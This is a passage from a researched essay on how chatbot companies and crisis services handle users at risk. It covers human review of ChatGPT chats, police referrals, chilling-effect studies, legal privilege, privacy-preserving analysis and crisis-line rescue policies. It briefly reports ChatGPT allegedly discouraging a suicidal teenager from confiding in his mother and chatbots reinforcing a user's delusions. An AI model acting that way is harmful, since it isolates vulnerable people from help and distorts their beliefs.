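A contractor could come across such plans. Patel writes that the project is entirely separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. If contractors have no way to pass a conversation to those teams, OpenAI is paying people to read about a suicidal crisis and grade the reply for tone. OpenAI could give contractors a button that sends the chat to a safety reviewer, who would look up the account. This would weaken the promise of anonymity, and some chats might be weeks old, but most users would probably accept the exception if OpenAI told them about it.

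### What OpenAI told users

404 Media, which published Cox's story, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer, then pointed to a help page after publication. The disclosure predated the story, as a June version of OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* already had a heading on authorised human access.

Still, few people read help pages, and someone who reads about "a limited number" of authorised staff and service providers wouldn't expect hundreds of contractors. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Patel reports that people routinely ask ChatGPT to keep a secret. Google's approach is better because users see a line in Gemini itself saying that people review some saved chats. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human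 review for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

That same month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" review millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

OpenAI's help page also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review. If Sophie Rottenberg had followed that advice, she could hardly have told ChatGPT what she told nobody else.

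### The anger over police referrals

Users had a similar surprise in August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed partway through a long blog post that it might refer threats against others to the police. Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many readers feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Others worried about swatting, in which someone makes threats while posing as the victim so that police raid the victim's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and could lose the confidentiality they need.

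The developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance and technology companies' part in it. The programme began with threats to others, and critics like him expected it to grow under public and government pressure. OpenAI now refers threats on less evidence than before and alerts parents about eating disorders and some violence-related bans. Each step had a reasonable motive, but the critics were right that the programme would grow.

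Civil-liberties groups responded differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants police to need a warrant to obtain chatbot conversations, a safeguard that voluntary referrals bypass. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called the policy an "entirely predictable course correction" and put much of the responsibility on those who had sued OpenAI and campaigned against it.

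Supporters of more reporting include the Tumbler Ridge families and Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator who favours a legal duty to report. They can reply that by the time a reviewer considers a referral, the user has already lost some privacy, and keeping quiet won't restore it. That is true, but a reviewer's knowledge has limited consequences, while a police file can lead to a search, an arrest or a record that lasts for years. The argument is strongest when the danger is serious enough to justify those consequences. It also doesn't account for the users who were never dangerous but stopped confiding in ChatGPT when they heard about the policy.

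### Whether people say less when someone may be watching

Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear who might see it. It may silence the people who have the most to disclose.

The experiment closest to a chatbot conversation is *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal matters and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This fits what Rottenberg's case suggests about why people confide in chatbots. But the participants were laboratory volunteers who faced no consequences for what they said, and those who believed a person was involved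 imagined someone listening live, not someone who might read a log later.

Soldiers do face consequences for what they disclose. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) studied a US Army brigade that had returned from Iraq, where soldiers' names were attached to their answers in routine health screening. The researchers also gave some of the soldiers an anonymous survey, and 1,712 completed it. Reported rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as high on the anonymous survey as in the routine screening. Some of the gap may come from who chose to complete the survey, but a difference this large suggests that many soldiers hid their symptoms when their names were attached.

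Therapy patients give similar reasons for silence. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 people who had concealed suicidal thoughts from a therapist why they did so. Seventy per cent mentioned unwanted practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. The sample is small and contains only people who concealed their thoughts, so it doesn't show how common concealment is. Their answers suggest many patients fear what happens after they speak more than they fear the listener.

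Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) came closer to testing an actual confidentiality policy. They randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it. With either promise, 46.5% of students said they would disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality. Students' willingness to return also differed between the two promises.

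| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing | 53% |

The exceptions put some teenagers off, but an honest promise with exceptions still worked better than saying nothing. This is encouraging for a company willing to explain plainly when it would alert someone. However, the students were imagining a visit, and most were not in crisis.

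Studies of internet use measure real behaviour on a much larger scale. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google search volumes for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after Snowden's disclosures. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped by about 20% after the disclosures. Neither study had a randomly chosen control group, and changes in the news could explain part of each result. Both also concern government surveillance, which people may fear more than surveillance by a chatbot company that doesn't report users to the police.

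None of these studies tests a chatbot alert, and no other published study seems to. ChatGPT's user numbers kept rising after August 2025, but they don't show what users left out of their chats. Monitoring might also have had little effect so far only because few people know that anyone may read their chats. An alert system that depends on users not knowing about it will work less well as they find out, and an ethical company has to tell them.

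A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit volunteers, ask them about their recent mental health in an anonymous questionnaire, and then have each one talk to a chatbot. Before the chat, they would tell a random third of the volunteers that no person would see it, another third that trained staff might read it, and the rest that staff might read it and alert someone. They could then compare what people told the chatbot with their questionnaire answers. To detect a drop as large as the 7.5 percentage points in Ford's study, they would need roughly 680 people in each group. They would also need clinicians on call and would have to tell participants so, which makes the first condition difficult to run with people who are acutely suicidal.

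How large a chilling effect would make alerts counterproductive depends on how much good the conversation does by itself. Suppose that alerts help a share a of the people who disclose a crisis, that ChatGPT's replies help a share r, and that alerts cause a share s to stop disclosing. Alerts then do more good than harm if

a(1 − s) > rs, or equivalently s < a/(a + r).

If alerts help 2% and replies help 10%, the break-even point is about 17%. If alerts helped 10%, it would be 50%. These figures are invented, and r could be negative. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from opening up to his mother, and a teenager in that position might be better off saying less to ChatGPT. Whether the person who falls silent turns to a friend or to nobody matters more than anything in the formula.

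### What the law protects

A user who tells ChatGPT about a crime or a suicidal plan lacks the legal privilege that covers conversations with a lawyer or, in many places, a therapist. Privilege is a right to keep a communication out of evidence in court. It differs from confidentiality, which is a duty not to pass the communication on in ordinary life. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts, reasoning that treatment depends on trust. The Court accepted in a footnote that the privilege must sometimes give way if only the therapist's disclosure can prevent serious harm.

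Many users assume they have similar protection. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health, and found that participants mistakenly thought the rules for licensed therapists, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it doesn't cover ordinary consumer use of ChatGPT.

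In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users wrote, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. By that reasoning, users' claim to confidentiality weakens as a company says more openly that people may read their chats.

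In July 2025, Sam Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that people discuss their most personal problems with ChatGPT and that the law should give those conversations the same privilege as talks with a therapist. In a September post, he wrote that OpenAI was lobbying for this protection, with exceptions for threats to someone's life and plans to harm others.

The proposal appeals to people who use ChatGPT because they can't afford a therapist. But professional privilege comes with training, licensing and a duty to the client, and ChatGPT has none of these. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge also want the shooter's logs as evidence, and a broad privilege might keep those logs sealed. A better version would belong to the user. It would protect chats from police requests and divorce lawyers, but the company couldn't invoke it when sued over what the chatbot wrote. Privilege alone still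 wouldn't stop OpenAI's staff or contractors from reading the chats.

European law regulates the reading itself more closely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health information is a special category of data that companies may not process without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. A chat about depression or suicide plainly falls into this category. An exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult who writes coherently about wanting to die may well be capable, so a company would be unwise to rely on that exception for everyday monitoring. Trusted Contact fits the rules more easily because the user agrees in advance.

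The GDPR also requires companies to tell people who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had sent a consulting firm comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agency should have told the commenters about the recipient when it collected their comments, whether or not the firm could identify them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but Constantin applies the same reasoning to Project Lily, so that OpenAI's duty to inform users wouldn't depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a chat. OpenAI could answer that its policies mention service providers. A regulator would then have to decide whether that tells an ordinary user that a contractor may read their private chats.

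### Learning of harm while exposing less

Some questions about dangerous conversations can be answered without anyone reading the conversations. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to do this in *Clio* (2024). A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model checks those descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups, such as "help with job interviews". In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

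Anthropic has since used this approach to study emotional conversations. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were of this kind, involving support, advice or companionship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one in 1,300. If OpenAI had tracked such a figure daily in the spring of 2025, it might have noticed a wave of grandiose delusions before the emails reached Altman.

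But Clio discards small groups so that nobody can pick out an individual. It could have shown that conversations like Brooks's were becoming more common, but it couldn't have revealed that Brooks hadn't eaten. A lone person planning an attack might not appear at all. Anthropic can give up some of this protection when it has a reason to. It used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam and removed them, which required tracing a pattern back to specific accounts. A company could trace suicidal users in the same way, but that would be a form of monitoring and would need the same safeguards as other monitoring.

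Detection on the user's own device can flag a user in crisis without showing the chat to company staff. A small classifier on the phone would score messages and respond there, perhaps by displaying a helpline or offering to call a friend. This seems feasible because Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a user's machine and can process 128,000 tokens at a time. Privacy Filter was built to find names, so a crisis classifier would still need its own training and tests.

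On-device detection protects privacy less than it seems to when the chatbot runs on the provider's computers, because the provider still receives every message. Its main benefit is that the system can act without a reviewer reading the chat, but that also means no reviewer can stop a false alert. At the 12% positive predictive value in the Raine example, about seven of every eight automatic alerts to a relative would be wrong.

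Apple's experience shows why people distrust even local scanning. In 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos bound for its cloud storage against known images of child abuse. Privacy groups objected that governments could demand scans for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan. It had also planned to tell parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude image in its messaging app. After critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents, Apple dropped the notice to parents but kept a warning on the child's phone, which lets the child choose to message a trusted adult.

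A notice without a transcript keeps the chat private only from the person who receives it. With OpenAI's alerts, a reviewer has usually read the conversation first. The recipient learns which user is in danger but not how urgent the danger is. ChatGPT could instead offer to draft a message to a friend, let the user edit it, and send it only with the user's approval. Nobody at the company would have to read the chat, and the friend would learn only what the user wanted to share. This wouldn't help someone determined to stay silent, but Raine wrote that he wanted somebody to find out.

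## Crisis lines: when to send help without consent

A chatbot can offer to message a friend, but the user can refuse. Crisis lines have dealt with such refusals for decades. Some callers who may be about to kill themselves don't want an ambulance, a relative or even a follow-up call. As a last resort, the main American line will send emergency services without the caller's consent, a practice called active rescue. Samaritans, in Britain and Ireland, leaves far more of the decision to the caller, and the American charity Trans Lifeline won't use active rescue at all.

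### How 988 decides

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. The US government funds it, and the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. Every centre must have rules consistent with the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which sets out five steps for counsellors.

1. The counsellor asks everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The supplemental guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
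2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it, and any "buffers", such as supportive friends or reasons for living.
3. The counsellor judges whether the risk is imminent, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts.
4. If so, the counsellor looks for the least invasive step that would keep the person safe and tries to get them to agree to it. They might write a safety plan together, ask a relative to stay the night, or arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health care to the person.
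5. If the person still can't or won't take part, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor requests emergency services with or without consent.

A supervisor must be available at all hours, and reviews every dispatch afterwards to judge whether a gentler response would have worked. The centre also has to check whether the emergency services reached the person. A chatbot company could usefully apply both rules to its police referrals.

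"Imminent" is as vague here as it was at OpenAI. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper by Vibrant's research director, acknowledges that two counsellors may judge the same situation differently. It cites 2007 figures in which one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. A gap that wide probably reflects differences in the centres' habits as well as in their callers.

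### How often help arrives uninvited

The 988 Lifeline says publicly that less than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, and that the caller consents to more than half of these dispatches. Drapeau's paper has the most detailed figures, which centres reported between June 2019 and September 2023.

| Centres | Calls answered | Sent with consent | Sent without consent | Sent, but person not found |
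|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local centres | 1,968,317 | 16,779 | 16,402 | 5,578 |
| National backup centres | 1,155,584 | 10,125 | 7,281 | 2,051 |

Together, these centres sent emergency services on 1.9% of calls, so the first half of the public claim is accurate. Whether the second half is accurate depends on how one counts dispatches with no record of consent. The caller had agreed in 46% of dispatches and had not agreed in 41%. In the other 13%, the responders never found the person, and the centres did not record whether that person had consented. The share without consent is therefore between 41% and 54% of dispatches, or between 0.8% and 1% of all calls.

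These figures are rough because reporting was voluntary for much of the period, and by the end only 20 local centres were still reporting. But even 0.8% is a lot of people on a line this busy. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 15.8 million calls since 988 launched in July 2022. At the same rates, 988 would have sent help without consent between 120,000 and 160,000 times.

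Critics think the true rate is much higher. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of state agencies in which crisis lines sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in one state. The survey also covered lines outside the 988 network, and a few extreme states raised the average. In the median state, lines sent police on 2.0% of calls. The critics have a better case about secrecy. In July 2022, they first asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for data on emergency interventions. The agency replied two years later without providing any.

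### What counsellors can achieve by talking

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline adopted a common rescue policy because its centres had been doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on crisis calls and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in only six of them. Eight other callers changed their minds, and the remaining 19 showed no visible reduction in danger. The network approved a shared standard in January 2008, according to its *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016).

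*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), a study led by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University, then examined how counsellors were applying it. Over nine months of 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk, producing 491 reports. Counsellors got some form of cooperation from the caller on 76.4% of these calls. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% and without it on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they thought the danger had fallen enough by the end of the call that no rescue was needed.

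Counsellors used active rescue on roughly one call in five when the caller's engagement with them was high and on more than half when it was low. Some of that gap must come from callers who were too intoxicated or too badly hurt to engage, but engagement still mattered after the researchers accounted for attempts in progress. Practice also seemed to matter, since volunteers, who averaged under seven hours a week on the phones, were more likely to intervene without consent than paid staff, who averaged more than 28.

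An attempt was in progress on 99 of the calls, and counsellors sent emergency services on 77% of those. In an earlier study by Gould, before the policy, the comparable figure was 38%. The policy appears to have worked, in that centres now send help for most attempts. But only 47 of the 121 calls that ended in emergency services without consent involved a known attempt, and counsellors on the other 74 were acting on a prediction.

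All these results are the counsellors' own accounts, and nobody followed up the callers to see who survived. Later, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they had phoned. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. These are impressive results for talking, but they don't measure the effects of active rescue, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part. This excluded the people with the most reason to complain about a rescue or be grateful for one.

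Deaths may have fallen as well. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a study that found 11% fewer suicides than projected among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024, with larger reductions in the ten states where use of 988 grew most. Other things changed in those years, and the comparison can't separate the effect of talking to callers from the effect of sending help.

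### What happens after an unwanted visit

Police violence is the harm people fear most from active rescue. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Americans with serious mental health conditions are 16 times more likely than others to be killed by police. This figure doesn't measure the danger of a single visit, since these people also meet the police more often and for many reasons other than active rescue. Still, Alex Taylor's case showed that the fear has some basis.

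A stay in hospital is a more common result, and the evidence on it is better. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom emergency doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had assessed for involuntary hospitalisation. Doctors admit the sicker patients, so comparing those admitted with those sent home would be misleading. But patients were matched with doctors almost at random, and some doctors admitted far more readily than others. The researchers used these differences between doctors to isolate the effect of admission on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not.

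For these patients, admission nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, adding 1.0 percentage point to a base of 1.1%. It also raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Admitted patients lost earnings and were more likely to end up in a homeless shelter, which may partly explain these increases.

The finding doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, who may well benefit from admission. It is also weak evidence about the effect of the police visit, since officers generally bring people to hospital for assessment whether or not doctors then admit them. Most of the patients had been reported by relatives, doctors or police, not by crisis lines. Even so, Gould's study includes 74 people who were sent emergency services without a known attempt, and those cases sound a lot like judgment calls. If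 these people resemble the Pennsylvania patients, taking them to hospital against their will could have made some of them less safe.

Callers' accounts support this, though they come from a less representative group. Leigh and colleagues drew on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. Some described police violence, forced medication and assault after a hotline sent responders. Others said they weighed what to disclose during a call, and one described the safety questions as "this gate that you have to pass". Trans Lifeline helped to fund the report, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. But Drapeau, who argues for the other side, cites a 2023 poll in which 41% of adults worried that using 988 would bring the police. CBS News reported the figure from that poll as about one in five.

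Nobody seems to have tested whether active rescue saves lives overall, although the Pennsylvania method would suit such a test. Callers often get whichever counsellor is free, and some counsellors send rescue much more readily than others, so researchers could compare later deaths among the callers each group handled. But centres rarely learn what happens after a call. A 2021 presentation at the National Academies listed the outcomes of dispatches among the questions that 988 should answer, and five years later Richard McKeon, who helped set up the line, told Pew Charitable Trusts that centres still needed this information.

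### Two services that put consent first

Vibrant Emotional Health keeps active rescue on the grounds that suicidal people typically remain ambivalent about dying until very late. Its *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022) makes this argument while acknowledging the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response." Someone who refuses an ambulance may be glad of it the next day. Research on survivors supports this. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that after more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide. Most people who live through a crisis don't go on to kill themselves, so preventing a death during one usually does more than postpone it.

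Samaritans starts from the caller's right to decide. Founded in London in 1953, it relies on trained volunteers who listen without judging and promise confidentiality. The promise has exceptions, which have included a caller who agrees to get help, a caller who can no longer make decisions, a court order, a warning of terrorism, and a child or vulnerable adult at risk of serious harm. Traditionally, a volunteer would stay on the line with a lucid adult who had begun an attempt and refused an ambulance, and would keep asking whether they wanted one. A 988 counsellor in the same position must send it. (The charity's Samaritans Radar app of 2014, which scanned tweets for signs of distress, was an odd departure from this tradition.)

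The reasoning is partly moral, because adults can generally refuse medical treatment, and partly practical, because a person who knows that the volunteer won't send anyone may stay on the phone long enough to change their mind. The evidence is thin. Gould and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which people who had contacted Samaritans reported feeling less alone, less afraid and more hopeful, but such surveys miss people who choose not to answer and those who have died.

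Trans Lifeline, whose operators are all transgender, has a stricter rule. In *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, the charity says it will contact the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to somebody else, or if child abuse laws require it. It makes no exception for callers who have lost the capacity to decide. It argues that a police visit is especially risky for its callers, that it can reveal a young person's gender identity to a hostile family, and that an ambulance bill can make a poor caller lose their home. These are also things that make people suicidal. The charity adds that even callers who aren't in crisis ask for assurance that it won't contact the authorities without their consent before they will talk about anything.

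In 2015 Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people. Roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they had felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. That is a serious problem for any line that relies on people to call. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, which is hard to interpret when only 30% had ever phoned a hotline. Either most of those calls ended that way, which is far out of line with every other source, or the quarter includes people about whom somebody else had called. The charity also says its approach succeeds more often, but it gives no numbers.

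Neither camp can show that its policy leads to fewer deaths. The case for active rescue is strongest when an attempt is in progress and the person is losing consciousness, since Samaritans would often send help then too. It is much weaker for a coherent adult who has done nothing yet and might keep talking. Services should tell callers at the start which policy they follow. Leigh and colleagues object that 988 advertises itself as confidential without mentioning that it may send police, and that omission seems hard to defend.

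### Crisis Text Line: ranking people instead of flagging them

Crisis Text Line, a US charity founded in 2013, has long used an algorithm that resembles a chatbot company's classifier. The algorithm, trained on past conversations, scores each texter's opening messages for risk and moves the people with the highest scores to the front of the queue. The charity found that some ordinary words predicted a need for emergency services better than the word "suicide" did.

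Scoring is much less risky when it only sets the order of a queue. Everyone who texts has asked for help and will get a counsellor whatever their score, so a wrong score only makes some people wait longer. If one counsellor becomes free each minute, moving someone from 45th place to first shortens their wait by 44 minutes and adds one minute for each of the 44 people they pass. Nobody receives a visit because of a score. The counsellor finds out within a few messages whether the score was right.

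In a survey that Gould and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of texters said the conversation had been helpful, and nearly half of those who were suicidal said they were less suicidal by the end.

Crisis Text Line damaged that trust by sharing data from crisis conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had set up. Loris sold software to help customer service agents handle difficult exchanges. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the sharing. Critics answered that a person in crisis can't meaningfully agree to a long legal document. Within days the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

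No texter is known to have been identified, so the harm was mostly to people's trust. OpenAI has since made a similar mistake with Project Lily. People who write to someone about wanting to die expect their words to be used only to help them, even if their names are removed.

### A counsellor on the line and a reviewer with a log

A crisis counsellor can ask what someone meant and suggest another step if they object to the first, while a company reviewer gets a finished text, sometimes after a delay, and can only choose how to respond. On all of Gould's 491 calls, counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk at some point, but on 278 they didn't send emergency services because the danger passed or the caller accepted something milder. A reviewer who read only the alarming part of each conversation and sent emergency services every time would have sent them on those 278 calls too.

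In crisis-line terms, a company that reports a user is a third-party caller, someone who phones about another person. Such calls tend to end more coercively. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues) covers 172 of them, and according to Drapeau, someone contacted emergency services in 58%. The figure for people calling about themselves in the 2012 study was 43%. In 2021 data from 163 centres, third-party calls led to 1,316 dispatches without consent and 744 with it, while the two were about equal when the person at risk had called. One would expect this difference when the counsellor can't speak to the person at risk.

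When a friend calls 988 about someone at risk, 988 tries to reach that person directly. Its guide suggests a three-way call with the friend and the person at risk, or asking the friend to stay with the person until they can see a professional. A reviewer at OpenAI can't do either, but someone who receives a Trusted Contact notice can do both. OpenAI could improve the notice by adding that 988 also advises friends and relatives.

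The reviewer does have the advantage of seeing the user's history. In nearly 40% of cases in the 2012 study, counsellors didn't know whether the caller had attempted suicide before. Adam Raine, by his family's account, described his own attempts in his chats. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, found that every service needed a name and location before it could act on an imminent risk, and sometimes had neither. A chatbot company may have both, along with months of conversation, but no one trained to talk to the user.

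### Transferring a chat to a person

A live transfer could combine the two. The first party stays until the second has answered, which is known as a warm handoff in call centres and as an "attended transfer" in a University of Chicago report on 988. A chatbot would offer to bring in a counsellor, ask what the user is willing to share, and keep the conversation going until a person appears in the same window. The user wouldn't have to dial a number, wait alone or explain everything again.

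By early December 2026, no major chatbot company seemed to have launched a transfer of this kind or published a trial of one. They mostly offer a phone number, a link or a banner. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but it has apparently not opened one. Holly Wilcox's suggestion that a crisis counsellor join the chat therefore remains untested. That's a pity, because a first trial would be simple. A company could show half of consenting adults in crisis the usual helpline number and offer the other half a transfer, then count how many in each group reached a counsellor.

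Capacity would be a problem. 988 receives close to 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week. If 15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were American and 0.15% of those showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be 270,000 people a week. If only one in ten accepted a transfer, 988's workload would rise by about 17%, slightly more than it grew in the year to March 2026. KFF reports that about three in four call centres were already short of staff in 2025. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 988's answer rates and waiting times for texts and chats had fluctuated. A chatbot that offered a transfer to a person and then left someone in a queue might do more harm than one that gave a phone number. The companies could reasonably pay for the extra counsellors, since their products would create the demand.

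The user would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Someone at 988 may send the police, so a person who fears being hospitalised, as Sophie Rottenberg may have, could accept a transfer and end up in hospital anyway. ChatGPT could explain this in one sentence and offer a choice of services. American users have fewer options since the government ended 988's specialised service for young LGBTQ+ people in 2025. That service had handled 10% of all 988 contacts, and according to KFF it may return.

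Transfer suits people who are ambivalent, which according to Vibrant describes most people in a suicidal crisis. ChatGPT's suggestions that Raine seek help all left him to take the next step. If a counsellor had joined the chat, he would have had less to do to get help, though he might still have refused. Transfer is less suited to other dangers. Allan Brooks would probably have accepted it in his last days of distress, but a week earlier he might have spent the call trying to warn the counsellor about global encryption. Someone planning an attack has strong reason to decline, and even if they accepted, 988's four-part assessment is designed to judge the risk of suicide.

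## Samaritans Radar, Facebook and school monitoring software

Crisis lines mostly wait for people to get in touch, and Samaritans volunteers traditionally let a lucid caller refuse an ambulance. In October 2014, however, Samaritans began scanning Twitter posts to find people in distress, without telling the people who wrote them. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicidal intent in 2017, and thousands of American schools and districts now run similar software on their pupils' emails, essays and searches. Like OpenAI's alerts, all three systems pass a program's guess about a piece of writing to a third party. They started years before OpenAI sent its first alert, which gave problems time to appear.

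### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar, a free web application, on 29 October 2014 (Samaritans, 2014). It checked the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed against a list of keywords and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. If they were, it directed them to advice on offering support. It did not notify the person who wrote the tweet. The charity called the alerts a second chance to notice a tweet that a friend might have missed.

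Radar tracked everyone its subscribers followed, so its reach grew quickly. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reported that 3,000 people had activated it by 2 November and that it was tracking 1.64 million accounts, nearly 550 per subscriber. The account owners could opt out, but only if they had heard of the app.

Many objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to support one another. Samaritans lists their main concerns: nobody had asked the people being monitored, they might start censoring their tweets, and bullies could subscribe as easily as friends. A former Samaritans volunteer warned about stalkers, according to Responsible Data (2016). A stalker only had to follow someone's public account to get an email when that person seemed most vulnerable. Petitioners asked Twitter to cut off the app's access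 to users' data (*Shut down Samaritans Radar*, 2014).

Samaritans argued that the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), disagreed in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reprints in full. The ICO thought some flagged tweets very probably revealed something about the writer's mental health. It also pointed out that an email from a respected suicide charity changes how a reader sees a tweet, especially if the writer was never in distress. Samaritans had not done a full privacy assessment, and most of the app's testers had some connection to the project. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law.

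The only accuracy figure is poorly supported. Digiday (2014), citing the technology site The Register, reported that 4% of flagged tweets were genuine. The ICO quoted the same number from the media, and neither explained how anyone had judged which tweets were genuine. Samaritans had relied on a 2013 study that found higher suicide rates in American states with more tweets suggesting risk. A correlation between states can't show that the writer of a particular tweet is in danger.

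Even so, a positive predictive value of 4% did not necessarily rule Radar out. Under the break-even rule from the Raine case, sending a kind message to 24 people who don't need it could be worth it to reach one who does. But Radar had no way to check whether the subscriber was kind, and better keywords would not have changed that.

Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it for good in March 2015. Twitter already had a gentler procedure, which the charity had described in its launch announcement. When a user reported that someone seemed suicidal, Twitter's staff checked the report and then sent Samaritans' contact details to both people, so the person at risk knew about the report and could decide what to do. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) asks the British government to bring every chatbot under its online safety law, but does not propose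 alerting third parties.

### Facebook's wellness checks

Facebook announced its system in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017). The software looked for patterns in posts and live videos that suggested suicidal thoughts. It also used the comments, since worried replies from friends are a useful clue. Facebook's engineers later explained that they scored the post and its comments separately, then combined the scores with details such as the time of day.

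Trained reviewers checked posts that scored high enough and any post that another user had reported. If a reviewer thought the author was at risk, Facebook showed the author helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. Facebook (2018) explained that if the danger seemed imminent, it might contact local authorities, who would visit the person for a "wellness check". The reviewer and the author could be on different continents. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a Facebook employee in Texas who reportedly alerted police in the Indian state of Maharashtra in November 2018 about a 21-year-old who had posted a suicide note, and police went to his home.

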